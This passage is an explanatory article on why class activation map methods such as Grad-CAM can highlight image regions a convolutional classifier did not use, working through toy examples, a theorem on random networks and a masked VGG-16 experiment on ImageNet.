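# Why class activation maps can highlight parts of an image that a model did not use

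## What a class activation map shows

A class activation map is a heatmap laid over a picture, meant to show which parts led an image classifier to its answer. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier with no working connection to roughly the bottom quarter of the picture, but most class activation maps still highlighted the bottom.

People use these heatmaps to check whether a classifier bases its answer on good evidence. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes classifiers that used bad evidence, predicting pneumonia from metal tokens in X-ray images and horses from copyright watermarks. A heatmap can easily reveal such a flaw if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed, whether or not that matches what a person expects.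 An unfaithful map may highlight the lungs when the model used the token, or it may lead someone to look for a flaw that the model does not have.

### The network underneath

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, which take in an image as a grid of pixel values and pass it through a stack of layers. In a convolution, a small filter, typically a 3×3 grid of learned weights, slides over the input. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the input contains the pattern the filter matches, which may be an edge in the early layers and an ear or a wheel in the late ones. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, or channel, and each layer has many of them. A step called ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero, and every few layers a pooling step shrinks the grid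 by keeping only the largest number in each small block.

The last convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each a small grid of numbers. In ResNet-50, a standard network, it produces 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 numbers each, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). The heatmap shows each position in the grid, called a cell, over one patch of the image. For a 224×224-pixel image, each cell of a 7×7 grid lies over a patch of 32×32 pixels. Some other networks have a 14×14 grid, for which the patch is 16×16 pixels.

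The region that can affect a cell, its receptive field, is much larger than the patch under the cell. A number depends on 3×3 pixels after one 3×3 convolution and on 5×5 after two, and each pooling step speeds up the growth, so in a deep network a cell's receptive field can cover a large part of the picture. Mucsányi and colleagues call it "a huge leap of trust" to assume that a cell describes the patch beneath it. The assumption has some basis, because the same filter passes over every position, so when an object moves to the right in the picture, the responses to it move to the right in the feature maps. But training does nothing to keep a cell's content local, because a classifier learns from a single label for the whole picture, not from a label for every pixel as a segmentation network does. The classifier may therefore store evidence in any cell whose receptive field includes that evidence.

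The head is the part of the network that comes after the last feature maps and turns them into one score per class. Heads differ in how they treat position. Many networks first apply global average pooling, which averages each feature map to a single number. Every position then counts equally, and the head needs only one weight per channel for each class. Other networks, such as the older VGG-16, feed every cell of every channel into fully connected layers, where each cell has its own weights. Such a head can use a channel heavily at the top of the image and not use it at the bottom.

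The gradient of a class score with respect to any number inside the network is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. A single backward pass through the head computes this gradient for every cell of every channel. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the current values.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the original method, CAM, for networks with global average pooling. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w^c_k$ for the head's weight from channel $k$ to class $c$. The map takes the last feature maps, multiplies each by its weight, and adds them up cell by cell:

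$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The justification is a short piece of algebra. With $Z$ cells in the grid, and leaving aside any constant term, the class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij}$$

The score is the average of the values in the map, so each cell's value is its share of the score. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead, which only multiplies the score by a constant.

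In an invented example, a 2×2 grid has two channels. The first has 4 and 1 in its top row and 0 and 1 in its bottom row. The second has 0 and 0 in its top row and 3 and 0 in its bottom row. With class weights of 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 8 and 2 in the top row and −3 and 2 in the bottom row, which averages 2.25. The head gets the same number by averaging each channel first, which gives 1.5 and 0.75, and then applying the weights: 2 × 1.5 − 0.75 = 2.25.

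Several display steps follow, each making the picture a slightly less exact account of the score. The first clips negative values to zero, the ReLU operation again, so the −3 disappears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argue in *Grad-CAM* that clipping helps because negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. Without clipping, their localisation error on ImageNet photographs rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This error measures how often the predicted class, or a box drawn around the highlight, fails to match the human annotation. The increase supports clipping for finding objects, but the clipped map no longer fully accounts for the score because it omits all the evidence against the class.

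The next step rescales the map, usually by dividing every value by the largest one. The toy map then has 1 and 0.25 in its top row and 0 and 0.25 in its bottom row. Because the highest value is now 1 in every picture, however weak the evidence was, a viewer can compare colours within one picture but learns little from comparing them between pictures. A single extreme value can also make differences among the other values hard to see.

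The last steps enlarge the small grid to the size of the image and lay it over the photograph in colour. The enlargement usually uses bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the nearest cells' values. This turns square blocks into smooth blobs but adds no information. Mucsányi and colleagues note that the enlargement has no theoretical justification and that the choice of interpolation method changes the map.

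### Grad-CAM and why it spread

CAM needs a weight for each channel, which a network with fully connected layers doesn't have. To apply CAM to VGG-16, one has to replace those layers with global average pooling and retrain the network. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this increased the share of ImageNet images for which the network's top answer was wrong from 30.38% to 33.40%. The map also explains the altered network, when the original may be the one people wanted to understand.

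Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is and gets the weight from gradients. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in a channel, and then proceeds as CAM does:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

CAM and Grad-CAM agree for a network with global average pooling and a single linear layer. Every cell of channel $k$ then has the same gradient, $w^c_k/Z$, so the average gradient is also $w^c_k/Z$. In the toy case, the gradients are 0.5 throughout the first channel and −0.25 throughout the second. These are a quarter of the CAM weights, and rescaling the map removes the factor of four. Standard ResNets have this architecture, so a Grad-CAM picture from the last convolutional layer of one is the same as a CAM picture.

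The Grad-CAM formula also works on networks for which CAM is undefined, because it requires only a differentiable output. Selvaraju and colleagues used it on VGG-16 without retraining, on a system that writes captions, and on one that answers questions about pictures. Computing a map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on such methods in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* and judged that Grad-CAM turned a property of one special architecture into a practical tool for explaining networks after training. Most later variants keep the weighted sum and change how they compute the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from, or what they do with the result.

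Generality had a cost, though, and it lies in the averaging. When the head treats the cells of a channel differently, their gradients differ too, and $\alpha^c_k$ replaces them all with one number, a channel-wide weight. As Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, put it, the method commits in advance to the belief that a channel is equally relevant everywhere in the feature map. Global average pooling makes that belief true. With other heads it is an assumption, and the algebra that made each CAM cell a share of the score no longer applies. (HiResCAM, the variant that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and skips the average.)

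### Four readings of a highlight off the object

Suppose a classifier labels an image "boat" and part of the class activation map's highlight lies on the water beside the hull. At least four things could explain the highlight on the water.

The map may simply be coarse. A cell that straddles the edge of the hull colours the water in its patch along with the wood. Bilinear enlargement spreads the colour further, because a bright cell fades out only at the centre of the next cell. On a 7×7 grid over a 224-pixel image, that is 16 pixels past the bright cell's border. No choice of weights can fix this because, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, a map with one value per cell cannot show detail finer than a cell. Coarseness can also hide detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that it explains why, in one case, their 14×14 maps failed to pick out the thin frames of bicycles. Coarseness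 alone cannot put a highlight several cells away from anything that the model used.

The model may really have used the water, in which case the highlight is correct. Boats in the training pictures float, so water is good evidence for "boat", and a classifier that uses it shows context reliance. Draelos and Carin insist that if a model has identified a train by its tracks or a boat by the water, the explanation should highlight the tracks or the water. Selvaraju and colleagues found a more troubling case in a classifier that they had trained to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine. Its maps highlighted the face and hairstyle, which suggested that it had learned a gender stereotype. They balanced the training images and trained again. The new model did well on a balanced test set, and its maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes. The retraining makes this example persuasive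 because it tested the suspicion by doing more than looking at the heatmap again.

Because a model can rely on context, a map's overlap with the object is not a reliable measure of how well the map shows what the model used. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes this argument about explanation training, with a case study of brain scans in which non-tumour regions are enough to predict the type of tumour. A heatmap confined to the tumour could score well on overlap even if the model had used the rest of the scan.

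A third possibility is that the head did not use the cell at all. For example, a filter might respond to ripples, so that its channel has large values over the water, while the head has nonzero weights for that channel only near the middle of the image. If those weights are positive, the averaged gradient is positive too, and Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by it, including the values for ripples at the edge. Those ripples then contribute to the heatmap even though this channel's values there did not affect the class score.

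Finally, the head may have used the cell, but the cell's content came from another part of the image. The cell over water has a high value because its receptive field includes the hull. This is contextual leakage, in which information from one part of the image reaches cells that lie over another part. It can happen even when the weight is correct, and even in CAM on a network with global average pooling, where every cell is an exact share of the score. The error arises when the map displays the cell's value over the patch of pixels beneath it. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that a map can miss the responsible pixel entirely for this reason, though they regard the worst cases as artificial.

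An unused cell and a cell with borrowed content both lead to spurious localisation, a highlight on a region that could not affect, or did not affect, the class score. Spurious localisation looks the same as context reliance on the map, but editing the image can help tell them apart. Replacing the water around a boat with sand should change the score if the model relies on the water, but leave it about the same if the cell over the water only held information about the hull. The test is imperfect because a boat on sand may be unlike anything in the training data, and that unfamiliarity may itself change the score.

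Proving that a region could not affect the score is different from proving that it did not. A region could not affect the score if no change to its pixels, in any picture, would alter the score. This can be checked by tracing the model's connections. If every path from the region to the score has been cut, the region is a dead zone. A region can still affect the score when the head does not use the cells above it, because its pixels may also lie in the receptive fields of neighbouring cells that the head does use.

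Whether a region affected the score depends on the picture. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a formula for the Grad-CAM weight in a small network whose head has several layers. The formula adds up the product of the weights along each path through the head, but counts a path only if every ReLU unit on it is active, that is, has a positive input. Different pictures activate different units, so a path that contributes to the score in one photograph may contribute nothing in another. A larger change to the same photograph might also reactivate the path. A claim that the water did not matter therefore has to specify what would replace it, such as slightly different water, a grey patch or sand, and the answer can depend on that choice. In a dead zone the choice makes no difference, because the score is the same under every alternative.

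## One weight for a whole channel

A channel-wide weight can highlight a cell that had no effect on the score, because other cells in the same channel affected it. Draelos and Carin identified this flaw in Grad-CAM in 2020, four years after the method appeared.

### A channel with four cells

Suppose that a network ends in a single channel with a 2×2 grid, and that the head is one linear layer with a separate weight for each cell:

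$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 1×2 + 0×2 + 4×0 + 2×0 = 2, and all of it comes from the top-left cell. The head has zero weight for the bottom row, so the values there do not affect the score.

In a linear head, the gradient of the score with respect to a cell is simply the weight for that cell. Grad-CAM averages 2, 2, 0 and 0, which gives 1, and multiplies the whole channel by it. Dividing by the largest value then gives the map for display:

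$$1 \times A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-left cell is the brightest, although the head does not use it. The top-left cell, which produced the entire score, is a quarter as bright. If the bottom-left value rose from 4 to 100, the score would still be 2, but the top-left cell would fade to 1% of the peak brightness.

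The fault doesn't depend on these particular numbers. As Draelos and Carin point out, Grad-CAM multiplies each whole channel by one number. This keeps the relative sizes of the channel's values, and it either keeps all their signs or reverses all of them. If multiplying each value by its own gradient would enlarge one and reverse the sign of another, the average has "blurred out" that difference.

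HiResCAM uses each cell's own gradient instead of the average:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication cell by cell. People usually clip and rescale the result for display, as they do with Grad-CAM. In the example, HiResCAM gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

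The four cells add up to the score, 2, as they always do for a head with a single linear layer, apart from any constant term. The cells of the Grad-CAM map add up to 7. The top-right cell is zero in both maps because its value is zero. The head would respond to the feature there, but the filter did not detect it.

Averaging can also hide cells that the head uses. If both weights in the bottom row were −2 instead of 0, the average weight would be 0 and the channel would add nothing to the Grad-CAM map, even though it would contribute 2 − 8 − 4 = −10 to the score.

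Averaging the gradients also changes the balance between channels. On a 7×7 grid, a channel with a gradient of 1 in one cell and 0 in the other 48 gets a weight of about 0.02, while a channel with a gradient of 0.1 everywhere gets 0.1. In that one cell, a small change in the first channel moves the score ten times as much as the same change in the second, but Grad-CAM gives the first channel only about a fifth of the second's weight.

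Real networks have hundreds of channels, whose errors may add up or partly cancel. Draelos and Carin traced the calculation for one photograph through a modified ResNet-34 with 512 channels and examined the dozen channels that contributed most to each map. Averaging had given more weight to some channels that happened to cover more of the object, so the Grad-CAM map spread beyond the places the model had used.

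Such errors can be more serious in medicine. Draelos and Carin also show maps for two lung abnormalities from a network that reads chest CT scans. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which made it seem that the network had based a lung finding on the wrong organ. These examples show that the two maps can differ this much in a trained network, but not how often they do.

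### What the average does measure

Selvaraju and colleagues say that Grad-CAM's weight captures the importance of a feature map for a class. The average gradient measures how the score responds when every cell of the feature map rises by the same small amount. In the four-cell example, raising all four values by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4 and, with the weight held at 1, also raises the total of the Grad-CAM map by 0.4.

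The agreement holds only for uniform changes. Raising only the bottom-left value by 0.1 raises the map's total by 0.1 but does not change the score. Raising the top row by 0.1 while lowering the bottom row by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the score but does not change the map's total. People use a heatmap to learn about particular places in an image, and the response to a uniform change is of little use for that.

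Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues put this in general form in November 2026. They arrange the gradients in a matrix $G$ with one row for each of the $N$ cells and one column for each channel. Grad-CAM in effect replaces $G$ with

$$\bar{G} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} G$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $N$ ones. Every row of $\bar{G}$ is the same, because each is the average of the rows of $G$. Geometrically, this is a projection onto a flat spatial pattern, and it discards everything about how the gradient varies from cell to cell. In the example, it splits the gradients 2, 2, 0, 0 into a flat part, 1, 1, 1, 1, which Grad-CAM keeps, and a remainder, 1, 1, −1, −1, which it throws away. The remainder was the only part that distinguished the top row from the bottom.

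One could still have all channels share a single spatial pattern, each with its own multiplier, but choose the pattern to fit the gradients. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that a flat pattern never fits better than the best shared pattern. On real images, they found that even the best shared pattern retained only 30–35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values), so a flat pattern could not have retained more. These percentages don't measure how wrong the resulting picture looks, which also depends on the values in the feature maps.

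### Heads for which the average is exact

The flaw cannot arise at the last layer of a network with global average pooling followed by one linear layer, because all the cells of a channel have the same gradient there. CAM and Grad-CAM agree at that layer, and Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives the same picture. They list ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet as networks of this kind. To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, they therefore had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling.

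If we replace the four-cell channel's head with global average pooling and a class weight of 4, each cell counts with weight 4/4 = 1, and the score is 1 + 0 + 4 + 2 = 7. The Grad-CAM map still has 1 and 0 in its top row and 4 and 2 in its bottom row, but now it is correct, and its cells add up to the score. A head that uses only the top row and a head that uses all four cells equally therefore get the same Grad-CAM map, so the map doesn't show which head the model used.

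Even if several layers follow the pooling step, the score depends on each channel only through its average, so every cell in a channel has the same gradient. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce the same map, although its cells may not add up to the score.

The equality holds only if the chosen feature maps feed straight into the pooling step. At an earlier layer of the same ResNet, further convolutions and ReLU steps follow before pooling, and the gradient can differ from cell to cell. Even the last convolution may be too early. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared the methods at the deepest convolutional layer of EfficientNets, which also end in global average pooling, and the maps differed. On brain scans, the typical Grad-CAM map put 1.65 times as much of its brightness on the tumour as a uniform map would, and the typical HiResCAM map 2.02 times. This is probably because an EfficientNet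 normalises the output of its last convolution and passes it through a curved activation function before pooling, so the gradient at a cell depends on the cell's own value.

Grad-CAM can have this flaw at VGG-16's last convolutional layer, because the head has a separate weight for each cell of a channel and nothing in training forces those weights to be equal. The standard version also has a max-pooling step between the last convolution and the head, which passes on only the largest value in each 2×2 block. The other three cells therefore have zero gradient, but Grad-CAM multiplies all four by the channel's average gradient. Any other head that treats positions differently has the same problem.

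### A theorem about untrained networks

In 2024, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight an unused area even without deliberately chosen numbers like those in the four-cell example, as long as the network's weights are random.

Their network has one convolutional layer. The input $\xi$ is a greyscale image of $H \times W$ pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The layer has $V$ filters of $k \times k$ weights each, and produces $V$ feature maps of $h \times w$ cells, where $h = H - k + 1$ and $w = W - k + 1$. After a ReLU, max pooling shrinks each map to $h' \times w'$ cells. The head is a single linear layer with a separate weight for every pooled cell of every channel, and its output is the score for one class. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps after the ReLU and before the pooling.

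The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The number of pooled rows, $h'$, is even, and the head's weights for the lower half of every pooled map are zero.
- All the filter weights and the remaining head weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.
- There are more than 20 filters.

For the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map, before any rescaling, then satisfies

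$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random draws of the weights, with the picture held fixed, and $m$ is the $k \times k$ patch of the picture that the filters cover at that cell. The norm $\lVert m \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the patch's squared pixel values, which is 0 for an all-black patch and $k$ for an all-white one. Everything else on the right-hand side is the same for every cell. The bound is therefore positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half of the map that the head cannot use.

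The part of the image that the model cannot use is slightly smaller than half, because filters applied just above the boundary also cover pixels below it. For a 28×28 image with 5×5 filters and 2×2 pooling, the feature maps have 24 rows, and the head uses the upper 12. Those 12 rows depend on the top 16 rows of pixels, so only the bottom 12 cannot affect the score. With 64 filters and $\tau = 1$, the theorem gives an expected value of at least 0.08 for a cell over an all-white patch. This bound means little by itself, since the display rescales the map, but it is the same at the top of the image as at the bottom.

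The proof starts with the weight for one channel, $\alpha_v$. Max pooling sends the gradient for each pooled cell back to one cell of the feature map, so the average gradient is the sum of the head's weights for that channel divided by $hw$. Half of these weights are zero. The rest are $h'w'/2$ independent normal draws, so $\alpha_v$ is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{(hw)^2}\cdot\frac{h'w'}{2}$$

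With the filters now held fixed, the feature maps are fixed too. Let $B^{(v)}_{ij}$ be the value of channel $v$ at the cell in question. Before clipping, the Grad-CAM value is $\sum_v \alpha_v B^{(v)}_{ij}$. The weights $\alpha_v$ are independent normal variables with mean 0, and each is multiplied by a fixed number, so the sum is also normal with mean 0 (a centred Gaussian). Its variance is the variance of $\alpha_v$ multiplied by $Y = \sum_v (B^{(v)}_{ij})^2$, which measures how strongly the filters respond at that cell.

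Clipping then sets the negative outcomes to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so the average becomes positive. For a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the average after clipping is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$. A cell with no filter response has $s = 0$ and stays dark. Any other cell has a positive average, whether or not the head uses it.

The last step is to average over the filters. The response of one random filter to the patch, before ReLU, is normal with standard deviation $\tau\lVert m \rVert_2$, so the average of $Y$ is $V\tau^2\lVert m \rVert_2^2/2$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, implies that $Y$ is at least half its average with probability at least $1 - 20/V$. Substituting this into the formula for the clipped average gives the bound.

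The number 20 comes only from this last step. The exact average is positive for any number of filters if the patch is not black. The simplified bound becomes useful above 20 filters, but that is not where Grad-CAM starts to fail. For 64 filters, the bound is about half the exact average.

### What follows from the theorem

The cell's position affects the calculation only through the pixels under the filters. If two patches are equally bright, meaning they have the same norm, their cells have the same expected Grad-CAM value, even if the head can use one and not the other. This is true of both the exact average and the bound. A blank white patch has the largest possible norm, although it contains no object or pattern.

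The reasoning in the proof also applies to a head that is not blinded. All the head's weights are then random draws, and each channel weight $\alpha_v$ has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation it has with the blinded head. The expected map is $\sqrt{2}$ times as bright everywhere, and rescaling removes that factor. Blinding half of the head therefore does not change the distribution of rescaled Grad-CAM maps over random networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show one such map for a handwritten digit, and it highlights some of the pixels in the blind half.

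These results are averages over many random networks. For any one set of filters that responds to a patch, the unclipped Grad-CAM value at the cell is as likely to be negative as positive, so clipping leaves the cell at zero in about half of the random networks. In their talk slides, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sum up the theorem by saying that Grad-CAM highlights an area if its norm is above zero, which is true on average but not for every network.

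Without clipping, the expected value would be zero in both halves of the map. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM's values are as large in the blind half, where they should be zero, as they are elsewhere, but not that Grad-CAM favors the blind half. HiResCAM would give exactly zero throughout the lower half of this network's feature maps in every random draw, because the gradient there is zero.

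The theorem does not cover training, because its proof needs the head's weights to be independent of the filters, and training adjusts the two together. Training could produce weights that cancel over the unused area or strengthen the highlight there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying random weights by citing work in which networks stay close to their starting point during training, but that work applies only in certain regimes. They also defend the restriction to one linear layer on the grounds that this has been a dominant design since ResNet. That defence is weak, because a ResNet has global average pooling before its linear layer, so its head cannot treat positions differently, as the theorem assumes a head does. Their experiment on a trained network similar to VGG-16, in which Grad-CAM again highlighted the blind area, is better evidence about networks in use.

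### Other rules for choosing the weight

Researchers have proposed many replacements for Grad-CAM's average, some of which use no gradients. Most keep the weighted sum, with a weight $\alpha^c_k$ that depends on the channel $k$ and the class $c$ but not on the position. A better rule for $\alpha^c_k$ may improve the balance between channels, but it cannot make a weight positive in one part of a channel and zero in another.

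The table below lists the rules, mostly as Taimeskhanov and colleagues define them. The last column applies each one to the four-cell example.

| Method | Weight for a channel | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Sum of the positive gradients, each with its own coefficient | 1/4 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average over cells of the gradient times the cell's share of the channel's total | 1/14 |
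| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the score when the channel is set to zero | 1 |
| Score-CAM | Change in the score when the channel masks the image, then softmax | 1 |
| Opti-CAM | Softmax weights that maximise the score of a masked image | 1 |
| Eigen-CAM | First principal component of the feature maps | 1 |

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so it gives the channel in a single-channel network a weight of 1. All seven methods give that channel a positive weight, and rescaling the map removes the effect of the weight's size, so they all produce the same picture, with its peak on the bottom-left cell.

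XGrad-CAM starts from the right values but still produces the wrong map. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) explains that Grad-CAM adds up a channel's gradients, while XGrad-CAM first multiplies them by the feature map and then adds up the products. These products are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the same as the cells of the HiResCAM map. But XGrad-CAM spreads their sum over the channel in proportion to the values in the feature map. The channel's total is right, up to a constant factor that all channels share, but its distribution is wrong because six sevenths of the brightness falls on the bottom row.

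Ablation-CAM sets one channel to zero and measures how far the network's score falls. In the example, the score falls from 2 to 0, a relative fall of 1. The top-left cell causes the whole fall, but removing the entire channel cannot reveal that, and the method then credits all four cells.

For Grad-CAM++, the fault is easy to miss, because its formula does contain a coefficient for each cell. In the form that most software uses, the coefficient is

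$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}\sum_{p,q} A_{pq}}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient at the cell, and $a_{ij}$ is zero if the gradient is zero. The two top cells of the example each get 1/(2 + 2×7) = 1/16, and the bottom cells get zero. At this stage, Grad-CAM++ has correctly left out the bottom row. But it then multiplies each coefficient by the cell's gradient, adds up the results to get a single weight of 1/4, and applies that weight to the bottom row as well.

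The coefficients also make little difference in practice. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, calculated them for 10,000 photographs in VGG-16 and found that nearly all the non-zero ones were close to 1/2. In one photograph, most of them lay between about 0.48 and 0.53. A few were extreme, including one below −1.3 million, because the denominator can come close to zero. Apart from these outliers, Grad-CAM++ amounts to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients left out of the average. Lerma and Lucas found that some software also leaves them out but calls the method Grad-CAM.

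Leaving out the negative gradients can make the fault worse. In the earlier head with weights of 2 and 2 in the top row and −2 and −2 in the bottom row, Grad-CAM's average is 0, so the channel drops out of the map. Replacing the negative gradients with zeros raises the average to 1, and the map again peaks at the bottom-left cell. That cell contributes −8 to the score, so the map is brightest where the evidence against the class is strongest.

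Score-CAM and Opti-CAM avoid gradients by running the network on masked images. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with the class score from a forward pass. The method enlarges a feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the places where the channel is active stay bright. It then sets the channel's weight by comparing the score for this masked image with the score for a baseline image. If part of the image is a dead zone, whatever the mask leaves visible there has no effect on the score. A channel can therefore get a high weight entirely because of the rest of the image, and Score-CAM still applies that weight in the dead zone.

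Opti-CAM builds one mask from a weighted combination of all the channels, and adjusts the weights for each image to maximise the masked image's score. Brightness in a dead zone does not directly change that score, so the optimisation does not directly push the weights towards a mask that is dark there.

Both methods also end with softmax, so all their weights are positive. Feature maps have no negative values after a ReLU step, so any activity at an unused cell makes it brighter. If some weights were negative, the contributions of different channels could cancel and happen to leave the cell dark.

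Eigen-CAM displays the combination of channels that captures the most variation in the feature maps (their first principal component). The calculation uses neither the class nor the head's weights, so it cannot distinguish a cell the head uses from one it doesn't. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that Eigen-CAM's maps barely changed when they replaced the head's trained weights with random ones.

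More recent methods also use a single weight per channel. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe SVD-Grad-CAM, from 2024, which removes noise from each channel's grid of gradients and then averages the cleaned grid into one number. PCG-CAM, from 2025, finds the main spatial pattern in the gradients but uses it only to calculate one weight per channel. Both methods analyse how the gradient varies over the image but discard that variation before they draw the map. LayerCAM, from 2021, instead weights each cell separately, as HiResCAM does, but uses only the positive gradients.

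## The masked network trained on ImageNet

The theorem covers only networks with random weights, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a full-sized network that cannot use roughly the bottom quarter of an image. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and measured how much of each heatmap's brightness fell on that region.

### Cutting off the bottom of the image

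VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutions, each ending in a max-pooling step, followed by three fully connected layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last pooling step, so the first fully connected layer receives a 14×14 grid for each channel instead of a 7×7 one. Each of that layer's 4,096 units has a separate weight for every cell of all 256 channels. They kept the weights for the lower nine rows at zero throughout training. They trained the rest of the network as usual, including the weights for the upper five rows.

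The mask cuts off 126 of the 196 cells in each channel, or 64%. The part of the image that the network cannot use is much smaller, because the receptive fields of the remaining cells extend far below the patches they lie over. Tracing the five usable rows back through the network shows where this part begins. In this direction, each 3×3 convolution adds one row at the lower edge, and each pooling step doubles the number of rows.

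| Going back through | Rows that can affect the score | Rows in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 5 | 14 |
| Three convolutions (block 5) | 5 + 3 = 8 | 14 |
| Pooling and three convolutions (block 4) | 16 + 3 = 19 | 28 |
| Pooling and three convolutions (block 3) | 38 + 3 = 41 | 56 |
| Pooling and two convolutions (block 2) | 82 + 2 = 84 | 112 |
| Pooling and two convolutions (block 1) | 168 + 2 = 170 | 224 |

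That leaves 54 rows of pixels at the bottom, 24% of the image, with no path to the score.

The same arithmetic explains why the mask has to be so large. If the head uses the top $r$ rows of the grid, the top $16r + 90$ rows of pixels can affect the score. For nine rows, that is 234 rows of pixels, more than the picture has, so zeroing the weights for the bottom five rows of the grid would create no dead zone.

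For training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a standard recipe, with random flips and crops of the photographs. They also trained the same network without the mask, for comparison. The unmasked network ranked the correct class first for 71.5% of the validation images and among its top five for 90.4%, the same as the VGG-16 that the software library PyTorch distributes. The masked network managed 66.5% and 87.0%. (A caption in the 2024 paper swaps the two networks, but its text and the conference slides of Taimeskhanov and colleagues agree on which is which.)

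Losing a quarter of every picture therefore lowered top-1 accuracy by five percentage points. Taimeskhanov and colleagues believe that the drop is small because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle. They did not test that explanation, but it matters little here because the experiment needs only a network that classifies well enough that odd heatmaps can't be blamed on a broken model. An accuracy of 66.5% over 1,000 classes meets that need. The mask also does not depend on any particular heatmap method. Taimeskhanov and colleagues contrast it with earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a network specifically to make its Grad-CAM maps misleading.

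### Why the blind part still has active feature maps

The mask comes after the last feature maps, so the network still computes those maps over the whole picture. The cells in the lower nine rows have zero gradient during training, so they don't contribute to the filters' updates. But a convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that has learned to respond to fur near the top of a picture also responds to fur at the bottom, where the head multiplies the response by zero.

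Grad-CAM's average includes the zero gradients of the unused cells, and one might expect them to warn of the mask. They don't. For channel $k$, with gradient $g^k_{ij}$ at each cell, the weight is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{\text{all cells}} g^k_{ij} = \frac{70}{196}\times\left(\text{average of } g^k_{ij} \text{ over the 70 used cells}\right)$$

The factor 70/196 is the same for every channel, so it cancels out when the software rescales the map. The final map is the one Grad-CAM would produce if each unused cell had the average gradient of the used cells in its channel.

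### Two animals in one picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of test pictures. Each picture had one animal in the usable part and a second animal of the same class in the dead zone. They drew 100 classes at random from the first 398 ImageNet labels, which are all animals, and made one picture per class for each set.

Each STACK-MIX image joins two validation photographs of the same class. The top 170 rows come from the top of one photograph and the bottom 54 rows from the bottom of the other, so the join falls on the border of the dead zone. The images were checked by eye. They look artificial, with a straight seam, and the bottom strip may show mostly grass and the animal's legs.

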